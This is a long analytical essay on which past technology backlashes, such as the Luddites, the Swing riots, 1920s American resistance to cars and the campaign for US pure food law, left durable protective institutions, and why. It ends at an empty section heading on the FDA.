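# Which past technology backlashes left durable protective institutions, and why

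## What counts as a backlash, a protective institution and a lasting one

Organised resistance to new technology is at least as old as the Industrial Revolution, when English textile workers broke the machines that threatened their trades. Some campaigns left behind a law, a fund, a certified mark or a public body that kept working for generations, while others left nothing. The difference matters again because many people now want to keep certain activities in human hands as artificial intelligence (AI) advances. Useful past cases include machine breaking, food adulteration, wild land, handweaving, recorded music, supersonic flight, nuclear power and sport. Comparing them requires a few definitions, because people use "backlash" and especially "success" loosely.

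A *technology backlash* is organised public resistance to a technology or to the way someone introduces it. This definition includes campaigners who don't oppose the technology itself, such as the British reformers of the 1830s who wanted a ten-hour day in textile mills but did not want to close the mills. Political scientists often use a narrower definition. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require the aim of returning to an earlier social condition, goals and tactics outside ordinary politics, and enough reach to enter mainstream public debate. Speyer notes in *Backlash* that scholars still dispute the term. The narrow definition fits technology badly. Opponents of an airliner that has yet to fly have no earlier condition to restore, and people who petition and lobby by ordinary means may want protection as much as people who riot. The wide definition also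 has a drawback, because it groups riots with letter-writing committees.

A *protective institution* is a standing rule, body, fund or mark that shields people, a place or a practice from a technology's effects. "Standing" means it works without a new campaign each time. A one-off payment to displaced workers or the cancellation of a single project does not qualify.

Such an institution is *durable* if it is still in force, and still changing behaviour, at least a generation (about 25 years) after the backlash. This number is a convention, but it is long enough that most of the original campaigners and ministers are no longer involved, so the protection has to last without their support. A backlash has *dissipated* if it ends and no institution outlives it.

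A law must do more than stay in force to count as a lasting protective institution. Britain's first factory act, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, stayed on the statute book for years but changed rather little in the mills. It barred apprentices in mills from working at night or for more than twelve hours a day. It relied on local visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, who often knew the owners socially, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. By 1819, when a House of Lords committee looked into the matter, counties had largely stopped appointing visitors, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, one of the few who still did was Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the act.

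### What the resisters want

People who resist a technology may want to stop it, to limit the harm it does, or to keep some place or practice free of it while it spreads elsewhere. Italy's ban on all nuclear power, which Rick Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) cites, was an attempt to stop a technology. The Factories Act of 1844 limited harm by making it a criminal offence not to fence dangerous machines, as UK Parliament recounts, while letting factories keep using them. A rule that bars motors from a tract of wild land, or reserves a mark for handwoven cloth, keeps a place or practice free of a technology. Supporters of such a rule need not object to motors or power looms in general.

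Whether a backlash succeeded depends on its aim, so the same outcome can count as a success or a failure. Cloud seeding, which scatters particles into clouds to make rain, was first used to help farmers. During the Vietnam War it became a weapon, and the public came to see it as a way of harming civilians. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) records that treaties then ended the weather-control programmes of that era, but farmers' cloud seeding continued. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes the work of the researcher Koretsky, who treats this survival as a sign that a change in how the public sees a technology may not be enough to get rid of it. That conclusion is fair if the campaign aimed to end cloud seeding altogether, but the campaign succeeded if its aim was to end cloud seeding's use in war.

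### How a protection ends

The plainest ending is *repeal*. A legislature votes, the rule goes, and a historian can date the event to the day.

*Hollowing out*, in which a rule or body survives on paper but loses its practical effect, is harder to spot. It can result from neglect, as with the act of 1802. It can also result from what *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) calls drift, in which people deliberately keep a rule unchanged while circumstances shift around it, so that its effects change. The paper's example is the United States minimum wage. Congress did not tie it to inflation, so it loses value whenever prices rise and Congress doesn't raise it. Opponents can therefore weaken it by blocking increases, without ever winning a vote to abolish it. According to the paper, a protection's vulnerability to drift depends on how sensitive its effects are to context,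 whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update.

*Conversion* happens when political actors turn an institution to a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade, and used the law against the unions.

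The definition of durability has to account for conversion, because the Sherman Act was still in force and still changing behaviour after corporations had converted it. To count as durable, an institution must therefore change behaviour in a way that still protects the people, place or practice it exists to protect. This is a matter of degree, and reasonable people will classify some cases differently. A list of statutes in force is weak evidence of durability, and records of inspections, prosecutions, payments and sales are better.

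### Lasting and making a difference

A law that follows a backlash can last for a century, but the backlash made little difference if something similar would have arisen anyway. The philosophers MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder split the value of any state of affairs into its *significance*, meaning its average value per unit of time, and its *persistence*, meaning how long it lasts. They use *contingency* to mean how far the state of affairs depends on a particular decision or event, given what would have happened without it.

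With some simplification the idea fits in a line. Let *S* be the good a protection does in an average year and *P* the number of years it lasts. Let *C* be the share of those years in which, without the backlash, nothing similar would have existed. The backlash then deserves credit for

*S* × *P* × *C*.

Suppose an inspection law lasts 100 years, but Parliament would have passed much the same law 15 years later without the campaign. *C* is then 0.15, and the campaign added 15 years of inspection. Those years may have done a great deal of good, but they are far fewer than the 100 that a celebratory historian would credit to the campaign. A law that lasted only 30 years, but would never have passed without a campaign, would have added twice as much time.

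*P* is more or less a matter of record, but *C* is always an estimate. We can estimate it by checking whether countries that had no such backlash ended up with the same rule, though this comparison is less reliable because countries copy each other. Innes notes that the British factory acts served as models for regulation in other parts of the world, so we can learn little from a similar act abroad about what Britain would have done without its own campaigners.

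### Do the machine breakers deserve credit for the Factory Acts?

Between 1811 and 1813 croppers, who sheared the nap off woollen cloth by hand, and other textile workers broke the machines that were taking their work. In 1833 Parliament passed the Factory Act, which barred children under nine from most textile mills. It also limited children aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week and anyone under 18 to 12 hours a day, and provided for four inspectors who could impose penalties. The fact that the Act came after the machine breaking doesn't show that the machine breakers brought it about.

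Some of the trades that had broken machines also backed factory legislation. *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* (2011) reports that framework-knitters in the east Midlands, croppers in Yorkshire and handloom weavers everywhere supported the early factory bills because they saw the factories as a threat to their standing and incomes. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) also describes a belief among working people after the wars with France that shorter hours for those in employment and legal limits on child labour would create more work for hand-workers. Limiting the mills by law would therefore give hand-workers a little of the protection that machine-breaking had failed to win.

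However, Parliament passed the first factory act in 1802, nine years before the machine breaking began. Its promoter was a wealthy mill owner worried about the pauper children in factories like his own. The act was weak, but Innes argues that later reformers built on it. They could say that Parliament had already conceded the principle of regulation and only had to settle how far it should go and how to enforce it.

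The leadership also makes the campaign hard to classify. *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* traces the popular organisation to the cotton spinners' union in Lancashire, whose members worked in the mills. They hoped that limiting children's hours would also shorten the adult day, since the mills could not run without the children. Richard Oastler, who became the campaign's best-known voice in 1830, was a Tory land steward, and most of its founders were Tories and Anglicans who disliked workers' organisations about as much as they disliked the new manufacturers. The Peel Web calls the movement's origins moral and religious rather than economic, which fits Oastler better than the spinners.

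After a parliamentary committee heard only the workers' side, the Whig ministry responded in April 1833 with a Royal Commission, choosing its members to get options more acceptable to manufacturers than a ten-hour bill. Edwin Chadwick produced the report in 45 days, arguing that suffering workers produce less. The Act followed, and the salaried inspectors that set it apart from every earlier act came with the government's version. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* names the anti-slavery campaign and the battle over political reform as the main forces behind Parliament's new resolve, alongside the ten-hour campaign outside Parliament. Neither account lists the machine breaking of 1811 among the government's reasons.

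Without the machine breakers, a factory act in or near 1833 still looks likely, because the act of 1802, the spinners, Oastler and the anti-slavery campaigners would all still have been there. Without the agitation of 1830 to 1832, the act would probably have come later, because the Yorkshire campaign had convinced the Whigs that they could not avoid one. The ten-hour movement therefore has a good claim to part of the credit, while the machine breakers' claim is weak.

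Fear left over from 1811 may have made the ruling class readier to give way in 1833. But Thompson's list of alarms for those years also includes an attempted rising in 1817, the Peterloo massacre of 1819 and the revolutionary crisis of 1831–32, so 1811 would account for only part of that fear. The Act also did not give the machine breakers what they had wanted. It limited harm to children inside the mills and offered nothing to a cropper whom a machine had put out of work.

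The case suggests a working rule that a backlash deserves credit for an institution when documents link the campaign to the decision and there is some reason to think the decision would otherwise have come later or not at all. The fact that the protest came first does not count as such a reason.

### Earlier collections of cases

Two earlier efforts to gather cases on related questions came out of research on AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on it. The aim is to learn when ethical concerns, or risks to other people, can outweigh a large concrete incentive. For each case the researchers record the key actors, the value forgone, the period and an explanation. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies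 not pursued* listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. A longer list of plausible but uninvestigated cases included airships and fracking.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that injecting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, against direct costs of $1–10 billion. Korzekwa, who drew the lessons from the three cases, gives the main reason for doubt: it is often unclear who could have profited, and so whether anyone in particular was tempted.

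Maas includes a wider range of cases. He listed about 160 candidates involving delay, restraint or abandonment after development, whether one party decided alone, several coordinated, or outsiders imposed the decision. He rated each case, subjectively by his own description, for how strong the restraint was and how well it might carry over to advanced AI. Many of the cases involve no public resistance. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it, and conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the French hovertrain project.

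Both collections try to explain restraint. A comparison of institutions needs a different focus, because restraint and institutions can each exist without the other. Maas reports that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them, so very durable restraint existed there without an institution. Geoengineering is nearly another such case. Scientists' disapproval makes research money hard to get and campaigners oppose particular experiments, but an informal taboo on research gave way quickly once the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, by Korzekwa's account, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. The factory inspectors of 1833, by contrast, were the start of a lasting system but restrained no technology, and the mills kept growing.

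Public reaction against early vaccine trials set the stage for today's ethics standards. The review boards that apply those standards in the United States date from a 1974 act of Congress. Because they still hold such trials back, they count as both a form of restraint and a durable protective institution.

### The choice of cases and its hazards

The cases come from different industries and centuries, and most are old enough for the 25-year test to apply. For each condition that might explain durability, the comparison includes a case in which the protection lasted and a case in which it failed or weakened. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a condition can matter, but it cannot show how often backlashes succeed, because the cases are not a random sample.

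Failed institutions are harder to trace than surviving ones. A surviving institution has an office, a budget and very likely an official history, while a fund that ran out of money in its sixth year may have left only a few lines in a local newspaper. Thompson complained that labour history neglects failures: "The blind alleys, the lost causes, and the losers themselves are forgotten." The machine breakers are famous even though they lost, so the failures missing from the record are probably the quiet ones. Maas describes the opposite bias for technologies. People remember the weapons that states built and forget those abandoned at the design stage, or assume that the abandoned ones would never have worked. The historical record therefore probably makes protective institutions look sturdier than they were and restraint look rarer than it was.

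A dozen cases are also too few to cover every combination of conditions. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. Several conditions will also tend to occur together. For example, a protection with rich defenders is likely to have money for its upkeep, and then it is impossible to tell from the cases alone which of the two made it last. But a dozen cases are few enough to study closely, to see who defended each rule, who attacked it and what happened when it might have fallen.

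Even then, the backlash may only have coincided with the real cause. Nuclear-powered aircraft raised safety fears and were very expensive, and either would have been reason enough to drop them. If a technology was already losing money, its developers may have been about to abandon it even without protests, and a ban on it will look durable for as long as nobody has a reason to break it.

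## How resistance dissipates

A backlash can end without lasting results because the state suppresses it. It can also fade as the technology's benefits spread, until most people would lose something if the resisters won. Sometimes the public comes to blame somebody else for the harm, or loses interest while the harm continues. Several of these can happen to the same movement, as they did to the English machine breakers and to the Americans who tried to slow down cars in the 1920s.

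### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, is the best-known account of how interest fades. He argued that American public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages, almost always in the same order.

1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public does notice.
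2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Something, often a dramatic event, alerts the public. People are frightened, but also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon without reordering itself.
3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Downs's example is smog from the cars that millions of Americans buy to get around.
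4. *Decline of interest.* Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that threatens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually in its second stage and competing for attention.
5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, though bodies founded while interest was high may carry on working.

An issue can reach the fifth stage before anybody has solved the problem. Downs thought this was most likely when the people who suffer are a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, and the arrangements that hurt them benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The problem must also be unexciting, or no longer exciting. Job losses from a new machine fit this description well, since a few trades lose their living while everybody else gets cheaper goods.

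Downs said that bodies founded while an issue has public attention almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded in 1964 for the War on Poverty and still operating when he wrote. Congress replaced it a few years later and abolished the replacement in 1981, so the office would fail a 25-year test. Some of its programmes, such as Head Start, continue.

Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency. This activity peaked either while public concern was at its height or just afterwards. In the policy areas where the comparison was possible, it was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before. Because the measure includes abolitions and reorganisations, it shows continued government activity on an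 issue, not continued protection. Still, the timing suggests that a campaign has limited time to get an institution founded.

### The laws behind the machine breaking

The English machine breakers of 1811–16 were unusual in that old laws already protected their trades, and they wanted those laws enforced. They called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice said to have smashed his knitting frame. In Yorkshire they were mostly croppers, whose work could be done with much less skill on a shearing frame. In the East Midlands they were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, and in Lancashire and Cheshire many were cotton weavers facing competition from steam-powered looms.

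A law from the reign of Edward VI, who died in 1553, banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of woollen cloth ready for shearing (Binfield 2004). It also required a seven-year apprenticeship. The knitters relied on a charter that Charles II had granted to the Framework Knitters' Company. They believed it allowed only stockings knitted in one piece, and it provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles" (Randall 2006). Some hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, were using wide frames to knit flat cloth, which workers then cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. Knitters had long used wide frames for pantaloons without dispute, but they objected to the shoddy stockings and to the low pay and untrained labour that came with them.

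By 1811 most of these protections were ineffective or gone. The knitters had petitioned Parliament in 1778 for a law to regulate their trade, and when they failed, Nottingham workers threw machines into the streets. The croppers and small clothiers fought to keep the old woollen statutes, and parliamentary inquiries took evidence in 1803 and 1806. The larger manufacturers campaigned for repeal and got it in 1809, more than 250 years after the ban on gig mills began. Once the worst of the riots were over, Parliament also repealed parts of the Elizabethan Statute of Artificers, removing the clauses that let magistrates set wages in 1813 and those that required apprenticeships in 1814. A period of intense resistance to machines therefore left the hand trades with less legal protection than before.

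Workers could not lawfully organise to negotiate with employers either. The Combination Act of 1800 tightened existing bans on doing so, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1824.

### Bargains, petitions and soldiers

In early 1811 the knitters took the jack-wires out of wide frames in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, which stopped the frames without ruining them. In March a crowd there broke fifty frames, and within weeks a meeting of hosiers recommended going back to the old prices for properly made stockings. By Randall's account this agreement seems to have held over the summer. It collapsed in the autumn, as trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames, and another round of talks that winter also failed. The knitters could win a price list by breaking frames, but many hosiers ignored whatever the others had agreed, and only a law could have bound the whole trade.

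The government responded with the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which made frame-breaking punishable by death instead of up to fourteen years' transportation. Nottingham's town clerk, George Coldham, had warned that informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man, and the Act did prove ineffective for prosecuting offenders. But Randall thinks that the threat of hanging, together with extra troops, transformed the atmosphere in the East Midlands.

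The knitters then turned to Parliament again, collecting over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill against frauds in their trade. A parliamentary committee examined their case. The bill had lost most of its content by the time the House of Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth told the Lords he hoped nobody would try to introduce such a principle again.

The Yorkshire croppers had lost that argument in 1809 and used force from the start. By early April 1812 they had driven shearing frames out of most of the small workshops that had bought them, but the large mills were harder to attack. Soldiers and the owner beat off an assault on Rawfolds mill that month. A few croppers then turned to murder, and others raided for arms. In Lancashire a crowd burned down a mill with about 170 steam looms. One firm announced it would stop using its looms, but the weavers won no general concession.

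Nobody can say how many people broke machines, because many blackened their faces and swore oaths of secrecy. Contemporaries put the crowd that attacked one Yorkshire mill at 300 and the one at Middleton in Lancashire at 3,000, and a magistrate's spies reported that 823 weavers had taken the Luddite oath. The trades were far larger, with about 250,000 handloom weavers in Britain around 1800, according to DJangi (2025) in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*. According to Randall, three generals commanded nearly 13,000 men in the disturbed regions, and local militia may have brought the total to 35,000. Smith, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, recounts that the authorities hanged seventeen Luddites at York within a week in January 1813, fourteen of them in a single day.

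Repression on this scale helped to end the movement, but Binfield also credits the lifting of wartime trade restrictions, cheaper food and some concessions on wages. Frame-breaking returned in 1814 and again in 1816, which suggests that the army had not stopped it for good.

The spread of benefits did little to end the resistance at the time. Whole communities kept silent to protect the machine breakers, and Coldham complained of how much support they had. Cheap cloth probably mattered more later, once households were used to it. By around 1860, the number of handloom weavers had fallen to about 7,000, so there were also few people left who would have gained from bringing back the old laws.

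### The Swing riots

Farm labourers feared the threshing machine. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, supplied up to half of their winter income, and a horse-driven machine multiplied each worker's output by about five. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing" and spread to 45 counties. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents and report that rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army ended the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

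Bad weather, a poor harvest and the loss of common land had also angered labourers, so it was unclear how much the machines contributed to the riots. Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines using official farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent where they found no machine and 26.1 per cent where they found one.

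This comparison alone does not show that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. The researchers therefore compared parishes by soil type, which was unrelated to the labourers' mood. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. These parishes had been no calmer or more riotous than others before 1830, but they had fewer Swing riots.

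Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.4 extra riots in the simple comparison and more than six in the soil-based estimate. The larger number is hard to take literally because most machines probably left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had ever advertised one. If one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, the estimate would fall to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. This correction is crude, but the direction of the effect looks sound. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns. Labourers who could leave for a factory job had less reason to riot, so some resistance may end because the people with a grievance move away.

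The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas the riots had hit. The 2020 article does not repeat this finding. A long delay is plausible, because farmers who had seen a neighbour's barn burned might have kept to hand threshing, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that machines caused riots. Even if the riots did delay the machines for decades, they produced no law that limited threshing machines or compensated the men they displaced. Their more lasting result may have been political. Caprettini and Voth cite work by Aidt and Franck that connects the riots with the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote.

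### Cars in American cities

Americans who wanted to slow down cars in the 1920s had advantages that the Luddites lacked. They could vote, they sat on juries, and many judges and police chiefs agreed with them. Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and half of these were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode featuring Norton. Cities held safety parades with floats depicting cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the streets.

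Most people then thought of a street as a public space, where anybody could walk and children could play. Motorists were the newcomers, so the obvious remedy was to slow them down. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour, but the police could hardly enforce such limits. Many people therefore wanted a mechanical governor on every car to cap its speed. In a 1926 magazine survey, two out of three police chiefs were in favour.

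In November 1923, Cincinnati voted on an ordinance requiring cars to have governors that would cut the engine at 25 miles an hour. Campaigners had collected 42,000 signatures for it, equal to more than a tenth of the population, but it lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Even if every vote in favour came from a signer, about two-thirds of the signers did not vote for it.

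Money explains some of this. The supporters' whole budget of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. They also had some good arguments. The ordinance would have kept out every visitor whose car had no governor, and a governor would not have stopped drivers from speeding downhill in neutral.

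The campaign nevertheless frightened the motor industry. Norton argues that car makers, dealers and motor clubs learned from it that they had to change what people thought streets were for. They did this largely by shifting the blame for accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major manufacturers except Ford, set up a news service. Newspapers reported local accidents on the Chamber's forms, and the Chamber decided for itself who was at fault and sent the papers its statistics. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, was saying that pedestrians caused most accidents before the first forms came back. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected a smoke screen.

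"Jaywalker" was an insult before jaywalking was an offence. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was somebody who did not know how to walk in a city. Norton traces the term to 1909, and in 1915 the *New York Times* still called it "truly shocking". Kansas City made the first jaywalking arrests in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*. When the police there tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit officers with parasols, and enforcement slackened. Ridicule changed habits more than arrests did. Motor clubs and safety councils had Boy Scouts hand out cards telling people that they were jaywalking, and at a New York parade a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Five large newspapers used the word in more articles in 1924 than in all the years up to 1922.

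Los Angeles turned the new attitude into a law that other cities copied. A traffic commission dominated by motor interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which came into force in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, to make bystanders laugh at them. In return for these restrictions, pedestrians got the right to stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody used this right because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

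Historians disagree about how much the industry had to do to overcome resistance to cars. Norton cites Scott Bottles's argument that the public in Los Angeles decided it preferred cars, but Norton himself puts more weight on the campaign to redefine the street. The Cincinnati result gives some support to Bottles, because voters rejected the governors by more than six to one before the news service and the Los Angeles ordinance existed. An official of the Automobile Club of Southern California admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population. As more families bought cars, more people saw the street as drivers, and they would have found it easier to believe that pedestrians were at fault.

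Resistance to cars faded in a decade when deaths were rising. In Cincinnati, cars killed 103 people in 1923, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. There were also more cars by then, so the risk per car may well have fallen.

### Were they wrong, or did they lack support?

The resisters were largely right that machines would harm them, so their movements probably did not fail because they misjudged the harm. Handloom weaving nearly disappeared. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in the countryside at 7.6 per cent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Binfield thinks that famine prices and the wartime loss of export markets hurt the Luddites at least as much as machines did, so they partly misjudged the cause of their troubles, but they were right that the machines threatened their trades.

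The technologies may have done more good than harm overall, which would explain why Parliament and the voters refused to stop them. It would not explain why the losers got so little, because many of them asked for much less than a ban. The knitters wanted properly made stockings at the old prices. Cincinnati's campaigners wanted to limit cars to 25 miles an hour, whereas some islands banned them outright.

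The lack of votes is a more convincing explanation for England, where few textile workers or farm labourers could vote in 1812 or 1830. But it cannot be the whole answer. Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors for cars, and the Factory Act of 1833 protected children, who had no vote.

The Cincinnati campaign failed partly because its demand was poor, and opponents could point to real flaws in the ordinance. The Swing rioters mostly attacked machines, which gave Parliament no proposal to enact. But the knitters lost even though their demand was fairly workable. They wanted a law against fraudulent goods, and a buyer could check a stocking for a seam.

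Weak alliances are the explanation that best fits all three cases. The knitters had sympathy from newspapers, a few peers such as Lord Byron and even some hosiers, but no powerful group stood to gain from their bill. In Nottingham the town clerk was also the secretary of the hosiers' association, and in London the knitters faced opponents of any trade regulation, whom their leader called "Dr Smith's Disciples", after Adam Smith. The Swing rioters were labourers and village craftsmen. In Cincinnati even the doctors and the trade unions opposed the ordinance. By contrast, the spinners who wanted a ten-hour day had support from Tory landowners and clergymen who disliked the mill owners and had their own reasons to help.

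## Who gains from the protection: food law

The knitters, the Swing rioters and the Cincinnati campaigners all lacked powerful allies. The groups that gain from a protection and will defend it are its *constituency*. When a new technology displaces a trade, the trade usually shrinks, as handloom weaving did, so a protection that only this trade defends should weaken too. By this reasoning, a protection lasts when other groups also gain from it.

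Two American food laws can be used to test this claim. Both grew out of alarm at industrial food in the late nineteenth century, and established producers who were losing sales to cheaper products backed both. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade, and the agency that grew out of it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), still regulates food. The other law imposed federal taxes on margarine, which began in 1886 and ended in 1950.

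### Why the early bills failed

By the 1880s Americans were buying much of their food in cans and packets from other states, and they could not tell what was in it. Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* describes a "strawberry jam" made of apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds. A congressman argued in 1885 that someone who buys paper-soled shoes will discover the fraud by wearing them, but that only a scientist can detect most frauds in food.

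Nearly every state had a pure food law by 1900, but only about half of these laws made an agency responsible for enforcement. States also had little power over goods that arrived from elsewhere in an "original and unbroken package". Only Congress could regulate those goods, and it took 27 years to pass a general law. Regier's *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation* cites a count of 190 measures introduced in Congress between 1879 and 1906 to protect consumers of food and drugs. Eight became law, and 141 were not heard of again.

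One reason was that the trades asking for a law disagreed about what it should contain. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes several of these fights. Hog farmers wanted action against lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and a bill they supported passed the Senate in 1892, but the cottonseed producers' representatives stopped it in the House. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted wording that would hurt the cheaper alum powders, so one camp or the other opposed every draft. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels to show that blended whiskey was a mixture, and the blenders organised against them.

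The makers of patent medicines, many of which contained a lot of alcohol or opium, feared federal checks on their claims of cures. They also had influence over the press. According to Regier, the president of their association put a clause in his advertising contracts with about 15,000 newspapers that voided the contract if the paper's state banned such medicines.

The threatened producers could therefore get bills introduced, but they could not get a general law passed.

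### Wiley's coalition

Harvey Wiley became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883 and made food adulteration his bureau's main business. According to FDA's *Harvey Washington Wiley*, Congress gave him $5,000 in 1902 to test preservatives on human volunteers. The volunteers came from his own department, and newspapers called them the "poison squad". Wiley reported in *Effect of Preservatives* that small amounts of borax or boric acid, taken for a long time, reduced appetite and often caused headaches and gradual weight loss. One to three grams a day caused distress and even nausea.

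Scientists disagreed about how harmful preservatives were, and the Secretary of Agriculture later appointed a board to repeat the trials. The original trials had a political effect even without settling the question, because newspapers everywhere covered them and made readers aware of both the additives and the pending bill.

Wiley also brought together groups that had little else in common. The General Federation of Women's Clubs set up a Pure Food Committee in 1904, when most American women could not vote. The committee wrote about 2,000 letters and sent circulars to every state. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against drinking, wanted controls on patent medicines because so many contained alcohol. Doctors thought these medicines were dangerous and also lost business to them.

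State chemists provided much of the evidence. In North Dakota, E. F. Ladd reported that he had never found a can of potted chicken or turkey that contained a measurable amount of either. But some state officials opposed a federal law, partly because it might make them redundant.

Firms that sold across state lines wanted a single national rule. "We have to manufacture differently for each state," a jam maker complained, and a director of a large Chicago wholesaler told senators that it took a lawyer in each state to know the requirements. These firms matter to the claim about constituencies because new technology had not displaced them. Instead, railways and canning had created their markets. They would benefit from uniform rules as long as they sold nationally, whatever happened to straight whiskey or cream of tartar.

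The press then made the bill hard to oppose. In the autumn of 1905 *Collier's* magazine began a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on patent medicines, and in December President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a law. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meat-packing plants. He wanted to win readers for socialism, but they noticed the diseased cattle instead. A large packer testified that meat sales had fallen by more than half.

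The dates only partly support the common view that Sinclair deserves the credit for the Act. The Senate passed its bill by 63 votes to 4 on 21 February 1906, the month *The Jungle* came out as a book. A socialist paper had already serialised the novel, but the articles on patent medicines had probably done more to persuade senators. The novel mattered more in the House, where the leadership seemed ready to let the bill die again until Roosevelt insisted on a vote. The House passed it by 241 to 17 in June, and Roosevelt signed it on 30 June, together with a separate law on meat inspection.

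### Evidence from two Senate votes

In 1903 the Senate had refused, by 32 votes to 28, even to take up a very similar bill. Law and Libecap compared that vote with the one in 1906 to find out what had changed. They used probit regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a senator voted for the bill. The factors included the senator's party, ideology and home-state industries. They measured reform groups' strength by the dues that people in each state paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union.

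In 1903 senators were less likely to support the bill if their states made a lot of patent medicine or produced blended whiskey, and more likely if their states produced straight whiskey. Temperance dues made no clear difference. By 1906 the patent-medicine and blended-whiskey effects were no longer statistically significant, but the effect of temperance dues was. Law and Libecap estimate that dues one standard deviation higher made a senator about 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes, and that straight whiskey still had a large effect, of about 39 points. They conclude that the press campaign turned scattered public interest into organised pressure, which broke the deadlock.

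The statistics are weaker than this summary suggests. Only four senators voted against the bill in 1906. The data show 71 per cent in favour, or 63 of 89, so the 22 senators who did not vote apparently count as not supporting it. The 1906 result therefore mostly compares senators who voted yes with those who did not vote, and is weak evidence about opposition. The effect of temperance dues also grew by only about one and a half standard errors between the votes, if we treat the two estimates as independent, and chance could produce a change of that size. The better evidence for Law and Libecap's conclusion is historical. After Adams's articles, petitions from women's groups and other consumers flooded into Congress.

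### From Wiley's bureau to the FDA

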